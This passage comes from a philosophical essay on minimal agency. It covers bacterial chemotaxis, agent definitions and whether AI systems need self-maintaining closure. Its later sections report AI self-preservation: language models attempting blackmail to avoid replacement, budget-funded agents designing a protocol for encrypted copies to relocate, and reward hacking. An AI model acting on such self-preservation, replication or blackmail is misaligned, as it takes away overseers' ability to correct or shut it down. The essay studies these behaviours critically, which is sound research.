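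The norm might instead come from natural selection, which favoured these receptors because the chemicals they bind usually indicated food. This explains why the receptors exist, but it bases the norm on the lineage's history, whereas defenders of closure want to base it on the cell's present organization.

The most plausible answer seems to be that the cell has a norm of its own, which is to maintain its metabolism, and follows it by means of an imperfect sign. Bickhard's example is a bacterium that swims up a gradient of saccharin, which is a mistake by the cell's own standard. People make similar mistakes with artificial sweeteners, and nobody concludes that they are not agents. But people can correct these mistakes, for example by looking for something else to eat when they are still hungry after a diet drink. If a failure of its metabolism could never affect what a bacterium approached,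 it would be harder to say that the cell as a whole was following the sign.

Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo's *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (2010) shows how such an influence could work. In their simulated cell, a product of metabolism affects the chance of tumbling, and there is no separate receptor for the food. A simpler equation than theirs is enough to show the main consequences. Let c be the concentration of some chemical, and let m be the amount of the metabolic product, with

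dm/dt = y·c − d·m.

Here y is how much product the cell can make from the chemical, and d is the rate at which the product is used up or decays. If the cell moves slowly enough, m stays close to y·c/d. Suppose the cell tumbles less often when m is rising. It then climbs the gradient if it can use the chemical, because y is positive, and wanders if it cannot, because y is zero. A poison that reduces m has a negative y, so the cell tends to move away from it as long as other food keeps m above zero.

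With two foods, m is close to (y₁c₁ + y₂c₂)/d, so each food affects the cell's movement in proportion to how much the cell can get from it. If a mutation lets the cell metabolize a new food, that food becomes attractive without any new receptor. In receptor-based chemotaxis, each of these properties has to evolve separately.

It is easier here to say whose norm the cell follows, because the process that needs maintaining also directs the swimming. But the cell can still make mistakes, since it would not swim away from a poison that damaged its DNA without affecting m. The metabolic product is therefore also an imperfect sign, though a more closely connected one. The 2010 model also takes the cell's boundary and means of movement as given, so it shows how metabolism could direct movement, not how a complete self-producing cell would work.

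Real *E. coli* combine both arrangements. Besides receptors for particular chemicals, they have one called Aer that responds to changes in the cell's energy metabolism. Cells growing on plenty of glucose also make fewer flagella. Metabolism therefore affects where the cell swims within seconds and, over a much longer time, whether it is equipped to swim. So it is reasonable to attribute even the receptor-based responses to the cell as a whole, although swimming towards a useless chemical is weak evidence of agency on its own.

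### Comparing the cases

The table applies the conditions to the borderline systems. "Contested" means the answer depends on a disputed definition or on ambiguous evidence. "Action channel" means the system's internal states can vary, while it survives, in ways that affect things outside it.

| | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Adaptivity | Action channel | Anticipation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
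| Candle flame | Contested | Contested | Contested | No | No | No |
| Tree of beads | Contested | Contested | Contested | Contested | Contested | No |
| Self-propelled droplet | No | Contested | No | No | No | No |
| Glider | Yes | No | Contested | No | No | No |
| Orbium in Lenia | Contested | Contested | Contested | Contested | Contested | No |
| *E. coli*, fixed receptors only | Yes | Yes | Contested | Contested | Yes | Contested |
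| *E. coli*, with metabolic influence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Contested |

The last column remains contested even for *E. coli* because López-Díaz and Gershenson's definition does not make clear how much anticipation is enough. Comparing the present with the recent past to choose a direction might qualify. The response to temperature is a better candidate, but the question about receptors applies here too, since evolution established the link between warmth and lack of oxygen and the individual cell only follows it.

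Each of the main definitions has a threshold. Barandiaran and colleagues give conditions that a system either meets or does not, as do Horibe and Suzuki, and Tsiokos requires empowerment above zero. But most of the underlying properties come in degrees. A cell's metabolism can have more or less influence on its swimming, and a system can register danger earlier or later. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for stronger and weaker normativity, and Horibe and Suzuki describe a spectrum from the minimal agency of bacteria to the maximal agency of humans.

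A single scale of agency is probably too simple, because a system can have more of one property and less of another. The droplet propels itself but does not renew itself, whereas the glider maintains its organization but has no alternative actions, and neither is obviously closer to being an agent. López-Díaz and Gershenson allow for this by arranging their conditions in a partial order, in which some systems rank above others and some pairs have no ranking. Cool and colleagues suggest instead that the structure of a system's attractors might provide a general measure of goal-directedness, which would put a ball in a bowl on the same spectrum as Lenia patterns and living things. Such a measure could help compare patterns, but if any score above zero were enough for agency, the ball would be an agent.

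Agency therefore looks like a matter of degree above a vague threshold. To meet it, a system has to maintain itself and regulate its exchanges with its surroundings in response to threats to that maintenance. Systems above the threshold can do this with more or less foresight, control and flexibility. Bacteria whose metabolism influences their swimming are above it, and flames and droplets are below it. The Lenia patterns are close enough that a clearer account of what it takes to register danger could place them on either side.

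## Whether artificial systems need closure to be agents

A bacterium makes its own parts, and a program that plays chess or answers email does not. For people who think closure is necessary for agency, this difference counts heavily against calling present AI systems agents. Their argument runs:

1. An agent acts by norms of its own.
2. A system's norms are its own only if its existence depends on its own activity.
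3. The existence of present AI systems does not depend on their own activity, because people build, power and repair them.
4. Therefore, present AI systems are not agents.

The first premise is one of Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's three conditions. The second comes from the theory of biological autonomy, whose defenders say that an organism's purpose is to maintain its own organization, whereas a machine serves someone else's ends. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply this approach to language models and deny that these models are autonomous agents.

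*Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023), by the biologist Johannes Jaeger, goes further, arguing that the architecture of current AI is too flat for the hierarchical circularity that natural agency requires, however large the models become. Jaeger recommends dropping the term "AI agent". Moreno is more open to artificial agents. He looks for the simplest material building blocks that could achieve the organization an agent needs, whether they come together naturally or in a laboratory. A closure requirement can therefore rule out the kind of artificial agents people build now without ruling out artificial agents in general.

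### Agents as the better prediction

Some definitions of agency do not mention self-maintenance at all. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that people predict some things mechanically and others by attributing beliefs and desires to them. They imagine an observer with two kinds of model. A *device* model maps a system's inputs directly to its outputs. An *agent* model specifies a goal and predicts that the system will usually do whatever best achieves it. The observer starts with even odds and updates them by Bayes' rule:

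P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Here M_g is the probability of the observed behaviour under the agent models, averaged over all the candidate goals, and M_d is the corresponding probability for the device models.

Orseau and colleagues compared device and agent models of a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device models predicted each move from the previous move and whatever was directly ahead. The agent models assumed the triangle's goal was to reach one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one in favour of a device. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were more than 900 to one in favour of an agent. The triangle still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away, because the device models predicted that path even less well than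 the agent models did.

For a thermostat, "if the room is colder than the setting, turn on the heating" is about as simple a description as "keep the room close to the setting", and both predict the same behaviour.

A chess program's moves are much easier to predict if it is modelled as an agent. Suppose each position has 30 legal moves and the device models give them equal probability. If the agent model gives a probability of one half to each move the program actually makes, each move favours the agent model by a factor of 15, and 40 moves favour it by a factor of about 10⁴⁷. Orseau and colleagues make a similar point about the network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo. Its goal can be stated in a few words, whereas its mechanical description is mostly a long list of seemingly arbitrary numbers.

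These results depend on which models the observer considers. A broad enough class of device models includes one that works out the best move and plays it. If computing time is not penalized, the agent models' advantage can never exceed the length of that device's description. Orseau and colleagues therefore consider penalizing devices for computing time. Everything may then start to look like an agent, so they suggest penalizing goals more heavily too. They accept that whether a system counts as an agent is relative to the observer.

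### Agents as systems that would adapt

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water very well, so the method might classify it as an agent, even though the rock would do the same thing if the pipe were wider. They propose that agents are systems that would adapt their policy, or way of choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world differently.

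Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it heads for only 75 percent of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it heads left, the probability is 0.3. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, the mouse should start heading left once it has had enough trials to learn this.

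Kenton and colleagues pair each variable with a second variable, its *mechanism*, which determines how the first depends on everything else. Experimenters change one mechanism at a time and see which others change in response. The mouse's way of choosing responds to both the ice and the position of the cheese, which shows that its movement is a decision. The response to the ice disappears if the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. The response to the position of the cheese remains even if getting the cheese affects nothing else, which identifies getting the cheese as the goal.

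Kenton and colleagues apply the definition to a thermostat by supposing that the heater cools the room instead of warming it. The thermostat keeps turning the heater on as the room gets colder, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. The same goes for a system trained by reinforcement learning. The training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy generally would not adapt.

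For a chess program, the corresponding change would be a new rule that whoever is checkmated wins. A program with the ordinary rules built in would keep trying to checkmate its opponent and would lose. A program that reads the rules before each game would start exposing its own king. By this definition, the second program is an agent and the first is not, although they may play ordinary chess equally well.

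A language model is a less obvious case. Its weights stay fixed after training, like the finished policy's. But if someone tells it in a prompt that a command now deletes files instead of copying them, a capable model will usually stop using that command to make copies. Kenton and colleagues consider humans clear examples of agents partly because it is easy to tell a person that their actions have new consequences, and the same now seems true of many language models.

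By the same test, however, an *E. coli* cell that steered only by its receptors would not be an agent on its own. Suppose an experimenter altered its motors so that the signal for tumbling made it swim straight. The cell would probably swim away from food, and nothing in it would correct the mistake. Evolution might correct it over many generations, but then the agent would be the cell together with the process that created it, as with the thermostat.

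| | Agent model predicts better | Adapts when its actions have new effects | Renews its own parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | About even | No | No |
| Chess program with built-in rules | Yes | No | No |
| Program that reads the rules | Yes | Yes | No |
| Language model given a task | Often | Usually, if told | No |
| *E. coli*, fixed receptors only | About even | Probably not | Yes |

Part of the disagreement is about words. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts Kenton and colleagues' idea under the name "functional agency", and acknowledges that AI researchers generally set looser conditions for agency than people who study human behaviour. If "agent" has two meanings, a language model can be an agent in one sense and not in the other. But giving the two senses different names does not settle what makes a norm a system's own, which is the subject of the second premise.

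### Whose reasons they are

A defender of the second premise can say that these definitions detect only purposes that come from outside the system. The programmers want the chess program to win, and the program carries out their wishes. Kenton and colleagues partly agree, saying that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

But where a goal came from does not determine whose goal it is now. People get many of their goals from their parents, and *E. coli* got its attraction to sugar from natural selection. The defender already accepts that the cell's norm is its own despite this history, so the fact that a program's norm came from a programmer is not enough to show that it belongs to someone else.

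The defender might say instead that a program has a goal only because an observer attributes one to it, and that the observer could just as well describe it as trying to lose. This objection applies more to Orseau and colleagues' method than to the causal one. If the program that reads the rules were trying to lose, it would respond to the new rule by trying to deliver checkmate. Instead it starts exposing its own king, which is evidence against that description. An observer still has to choose which variables to study, but after that cannot attribute just any goal to the program.

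So a system without closure can have a standard that does not depend entirely on the observer. A defender of the closure requirement may be right that winning does not matter *to* the program. But the enactive argument from precariousness showed at most that a cell's organization determines what counts as failure, and something similar seems true of the program. The defender needs to explain why a system's dependence on its own activity makes a standard the system's own norm, when being organized to meet that standard does not.

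### Acting against one's own survival

Agents that give up their lives are also a problem for the second premise. The salmon that die after spawning are one case. A harder one is a person who runs into a burning building to save a stranger, knowing that they will probably die. If an agent's norms come from its own persistence, the rescue looks like a mistake, but it is one of the clearest examples of a person acting for a reason.

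Defenders can attribute the salmon's norm to its lineage, but that reply works less well for the rescuer, who may not belong to any group that benefits.

Another reply uses Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's definition, which allows an action to maintain a habit or commitment instead of the body. Someone who has helped strangers for forty years has maintained a commitment to helping them by acting on it. But the commitment ends when that person dies in the fire, so this action does not maintain it either.

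A weaker version of the theory avoids the difficulty by requiring the agent to maintain itself without requiring each of its actions to help it do so. The rescuer is then an agent because she is alive, and she can have norms that conflict with staying alive. This is probably the best reply, but it gives up some of the theory's appeal. If a norm no longer has to serve survival, it is less clear why only something that maintains itself can have one. Perhaps norms have to grow out of bodily needs, as a child's wish to please its parents may grow out of its dependence on them. That may be how humans come to have values, but it doesn't show that values can't arise in other ways.

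A robot might carry someone out of the same building even though its controller predicts that the heat will destroy it. The defender can reasonably say that the robot has made no sacrifice because it had nothing to lose. But a sacrifice requires more than an action does, so the robot may still have acted.

Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, argues against artificial agency without relying on self-preservation. He thinks that the essence of life is change and that any particular organism is a temporary constraint on it. Clinging to one's present form no matter what, he says, is characteristic of cancer. In his view, agency depends on how a system's behaviour relates to the random fluctuations of its physical parts. In an organism, small fluctuations combine to drive what the whole does. A digital computer suppresses them, because a program works only if noise does not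 turn a 0 into a 1. Kiefer therefore concludes that simulated agents have no motivation of their own, and that real motivation would require what he calls *mortal computation*, in which the software cannot survive the loss of its hardware.

He thinks this explains why AI systems exploit their rewards. His example is a cleaning robot that avoids looking at messy rooms because it is rewarded when its sensors register no mess. He argues that a simulated agent has no grounds for declining such a shortcut, because it can judge a change to its goals only by its current goals, and the program that interprets those goals acts like a law of nature. Living things can revise their motives at any level, as people do when they change their habits or learn to overcome a fear.

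The comparison with a law of nature seems to support the opposite conclusion. Nobody can revise the physical laws that govern neurons, but people can still change their habits because those laws allow such patterns to change. A program can also allow some of its patterns to change while its basic instructions stay fixed. Noise does not seem to make the difference either. A chess program that used noise from its own circuits to choose between equally good moves would not thereby care about winning. Kiefer treats replacing software randomness with hardware randomness as only a first step, since in organisms the connection runs through the whole system, but he does not say how far it has to run. His broad notion of life also includes fire, his main illustration, so it does not help a defender who wants to exclude the flame.

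### Built, powered and repaired by others

The third premise has to be that an AI system's activity does not renew its parts. Being built and supplied from outside cannot disqualify AI systems, since a newborn baby depends on others for food, and a patient on dialysis depends on a machine and the people who run it.

Even then, an AI system's existence can depend indirectly on its activity. A company may withdraw a model that customers dislike and keep buying servers for one that makes money. The defender can answer that people's decisions come between the model's activity and its upkeep, whereas Montévil and Mossio require constraints to depend on each other directly. This requirement is reasonable, but it would let an AI system satisfy the premise by controlling robots, provided they renewed its parts directly enough.

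The philosophers Mario Villalobos and Joe Dewhurst argue that a computational system can be operationally closed. A Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, shows why this is plausible. It has a tape of symbols and a head that reads a symbol, writes another in its place and moves along. The head chooses each new symbol based on its internal state and the symbol it reads, and its later states depend on what it has written. Reading and writing enable each other, so a physical Turing machine seems to meet Di Paolo's condition for operational closure. Varela counted the nervous system as closed for a similar reason.

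The objection is that the machine changes the symbols on its tape but makes neither the tape nor the head. Like Ashby's systems, it is a set of fixed components whose states change, so it is not autopoietic. A nervous system does not make molecules by sending signals either, but it belongs to a body that makes them. On this view, a computer can have closure of operations but not the kind a cell has.

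This objection is right about cells, but it leaves open whether agency needs closure of that kind. Computer memory shows how a stored pattern could be precarious. In the most common type, each bit is stored as a small electric charge that leaks away, and the data lasts only because a circuit reads and rewrites every bit about every 64 milliseconds. An ordinary memory chip is still a poor example of self-maintenance, since the circuit would refresh random bits just as well. But an engineer could let a program control the circuit that refreshes it. The program and the charges that store it would then depend on each other, and the program would vanish soon after it stopped working.

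The program would not make the chip, just as a glider does not make its grid, so anyone who requires material self-production would not count the program as an agent. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde would find it harder to exclude the program for that reason alone, because they allow the processes that an agent maintains to be patterns of neural activity. They could still exclude it if nothing it did to its surroundings helped keep it going. For them, whether AI systems meet the organizational conditions depends mostly on how engineers build them.

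### Agents on a budget

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, June 2026) describes an attempt to give language-model agents a need to maintain themselves. Six agents ran for about twelve weeks with access to the internet, a shared chat server and payment services. Two used Claude Sonnet 4.6, two used Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the other two used GPT-5.4 and a smaller model that ran locally.

The language models themselves retain nothing between sessions. A timer wakes each agent, and surrounding programs give it memories, news and things it could do. The agent also reads files that describe who it is and how it should act, and it can rewrite them for its next session. Every call to a model uses money from the agent's budget, and the researchers treat running out of money as death.

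The starting balance was $600, and none of the agents earned enough to keep going, so on 9 May the researchers introduced a basic income of $15 a day. On day 85, a stranger paid $5, a third of a day's basic income, for a book of essays by an agent called sami. This was the first money any of the agents had earned outside a task set by the researchers.

The agents became more active. Masumori and colleagues counted a chat message as spontaneous if nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes, and the share of spontaneous messages rose until they were the majority. It also became easier to tell the agents apart by their self-directed writing, though not by their conversation. The agents warned one another about a fraudulent marketplace and devised a system for vouching for one another's continuity.

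But in late April, Masumori and colleagues had removed an instruction saying that the agents had no independent goals and should not pursue self-preservation. They had also told the agents that they were artificial life, living in the real world. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate emergent behavior from the effects of these changes. The agents could also find out about the project, people set up accounts and repaired failures for them, and the software kept changing during the run. The researchers describe the work as a proof of concept and claim neither closure nor autopoiesis.

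The budget makes an agent's persistence depend on its activity, as metabolism does for an organism, but an agent that runs out of money doesn't decay. It stops because the researchers stop paying for its model calls. Someone who topped up the account a year later could restart it with its files intact, much as Nave's control centre can restart after a blackout. A rule of the experiment defines the agent's death, as one did for Kolchinsky and Wolpert's simulated food-seeker.

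The files that the agents rewrite are a better candidate for closure. An agent's self-description influences its actions, which influence the next version of the description. Early on, a timer set to five minutes woke sami dozens of times a night and used up most of its daily budget. After the researchers lengthened the interval, the agent chose its name and rewrote its self-description around a message to "the next self who wakes up". This resembles a habit that lasts because the system keeps acting on it. To find out whether the loop maintains the description, the researchers could damage the file and see whether the agent restored it from its memories, as in Goertzel's proposed test. Even a full recovery would be evidence of repair but not of precariousness, because the file would not decay if the agent did nothing.

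Masumori and colleagues observe that a language model that can solve a problem someone gives it is much weaker at finding and solving problems whose solutions would help it persist. Finding such problems is the greater part of what most organisms do.

### Behaviour selected by survival

*Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, September 2026) describes a simpler experiment that studies persistence without a language model. The paper proposes giving AI agents an internal drive that determines whether they continue, stop or change what they are doing, while a separate reasoning model would work out how. It tests only whether something like a drive can arise without reasoning or an explicit goal.

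A simulated body moves around a virtual dish with a food source. A controller steers the body until a clock runs out, and the clock runs twenty times more slowly near the food. A slightly altered copy of a surviving controller then takes over the same body. The controller receives no reward and has no information about how much time it has left. In the worlds where it can use its senses, it has only twenty adjustable parameters. A simple guidance signal also pushes the body towards an estimate of where the food is.

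In the first world, that estimate was fairly accurate, and selection favoured controllers that pushed steadily backwards. The push kept the body too slow to turn, which happened to hold it just inside the feeding area. Shkolnikov had expected the controllers to learn to steer by their senses, so he made the estimate out of date in a second world. There, the controllers used a local signal from the food. In three runs, they spent 68, 74 and 86 percent of the time near the food, compared with 40.5 percent for the best controller that pushed constantly without sensing.

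He then reversed the signal, so that food on the left seemed to be on the right. Controllers that could no longer change spent less than one percent of their time near the food. Populations that continued to vary recovered to above the 40.5 percent baseline in all three runs. The reversal resembles the change that Kenton and colleagues use to detect agents, and the result is similar, in that the frozen policy fails but the policy together with the process that produces it adapts.

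The population therefore adapts without anyone telling it what to do, but the clock still supplies a standard. Shkolnikov acknowledges that differential survival amounts to a fitness criterion for the population. If he had made the clock run slowly far from the food instead, the same process would presumably have favoured controllers that avoided it. The controllers do not repair the body or make the copies, and the body never wears out. Only the simulation's rules make their persistence depend on where they steer.

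Shkolnikov also states that the experiment does not show self-preservation by an individual controller, and that three runs are too few to compare methods of adaptation. He has not tested the combined system of drive and reasoning model. The results do show that a system can develop useful behaviour without anyone specifying a goal for it. This weakens the idea that every purpose in a machine comes from a designer, but it does not show that the machine has closure.

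### Survival as a means and as an end

An AI system may preserve itself even if none of its norms come from its own persistence. A robot that has to fetch coffee cannot do so if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it doesn't value running. Researchers call this *instrumental* self-preservation. An agent that values survival for its own sake has survival as a *terminal* goal.

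Altman (2026), in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, distinguishes two types of agent by what they maximize. The first maximizes the expected number of time steps it stays alive, and the second maximizes the reward from its task. Both give less weight to later steps. If each step counts for 90 percent as much as the one before, an agent of the first type that stays alive forever scores 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

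Suppose the task also gives a reward of 1 per step, and we offer each agent a final job that gives a reward of 5 but destroys the agent. Both refuse. For the agent that cares about its task, continuing is worth 10, which is more than 5, and the agent that cares about survival would lose nearly all its future. If the job's reward is 20, the first agent accepts and the second still refuses. They behave differently only when survival and the task conflict.

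Neither agent has norms of its own in the organizational sense. A programmer can give a system the goal "stay alive" as easily as "fetch coffee", but adding a survival goal does not make the system precarious. Conversely, a bacterium need not represent survival as a goal. Evidence that an AI system values survival for its own sake would therefore show what its goal is, but not that the goal arises from its own persistence.

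Altman's Unified Continuation-Interest Protocol is meant to distinguish the two types of agent without waiting for a conflict. It records 100 steps of an agent's movement around a 10-by-10 grid that contains a goal and a shutdown trap. It then feeds these records to a statistical model that has eight hidden units and uses mathematics from quantum physics but runs on an ordinary computer. Finally, the protocol splits the hidden units in half and measures the entropy of one half. Altman hypothesizes that terminal survival goals link the two halves more strongly, which should produce higher entropy.

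The main experiment used 30 records for each type of agent. Average entropy was 0.381 higher for agents with a terminal goal, and the protocol classified every type correctly. Entropy also rose overall as Altman gave survival more weight in an agent's goal, with a correlation of 0.934.

The statistical support is weaker than it appears from these figures. Altman says in a footnote that the significance test comes from a later run, with nominally the same settings, in which the difference was 0.577. The file for that run records that the run does not match the original. A third run, which he used to plot the distributions, does not exactly reproduce the original figure either. Other experiments in the paper with the same number of hidden units or the same grid size give differences of 0.038, 0.241 and 0.863. Altman attributes some of this variation to the amount of data and training.

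The protocol also failed several of his own checks. It wrongly flagged 40 to 75 percent of agents that imitated a terminal survival goal and 40 percent of agents with highly random behaviour. When he applied the trained model to a different environment, the difference was slightly negative. He concludes that the protocol is not ready for use outside the original setting.

The protocol's only input is a record of what the agent did and what happened to it, so two agents with identical records would get identical scores. It may detect differences that a person would overlook, but it cannot identify the goal behind the behaviour. Altman's formula for the energy of the hidden units also has no term linking one unit to another. The formula as written therefore makes the two halves independent for any given input, so the entropy measures how random one half is, not how tightly the halves are connected.

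A more direct test would let an agent complete its task by shutting itself down, and would vary the reward for doing so. An agent that preserved itself only as a means should shut itself down once the reward was high enough. This would not detect an agent that recognized the test and hid its preference, but the results would be easier to interpret.

### Harm without closure

A system can lack agency in the organizational sense and still make plans, act on them and do harm. A chess program can trap an opponent's queen without having a metabolism. Masumori and colleagues cite tests by other researchers in which language models attempted blackmail to avoid being replaced. Such a threat would affect its target in the same way whether or not the model had norms of its own.

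A system can also cause harm without intending to. Kenton and colleagues discuss a content recommender that learns from a model of its users and is rewarded for the clicks that the model predicts, not for actual clicks. If the designers built that model from data about how people respond to recommendations, the recommender's policy will depend on how its recommendations change people's opinions, even though the designers might think it has no incentive to change them. It can then influence people in a goal-directed way without closure or anything like a need to survive.

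Kiefer takes AI systems' lack of real motivation as a reason to worry less that they will spontaneously become successful schemers. This does not follow if a system can plan and pursue a goal without valuing anything in his sense. He is more convincing when he warns against trusting a system because it *seems* to have coherent values. Its behaviour may not carry over to new situations, which would be a reason for more caution.

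Closure could still matter for safety, because a system that re-creates what it needs to run is harder to stop. The agents in OpenLife designed a protocol for agreeing as a group that one agent's host computer had failed and allowing an encrypted copy of that agent to move elsewhere. Shkolnikov lists the survival of copies after a shutdown as a risk he has not tested. He suggests keeping credentials, replication and access to resources under external control, which makes sense whether or not the system is an agent.

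What designers would need to change depends on the type of self-preservation. If a system resists shutdown only because shutdown would interrupt its task, they could try rewarding it equally for stopping when asked. That would not work on a system whose goal was to keep running, so they would have to change the goal itself. If a system had norms that arose from its own persistence, designers would also have to ask whether switching it off could wrong it. Altman hopes his measure could eventually help with that question, but he says someone would first have to show that it tracks something morally relevant.
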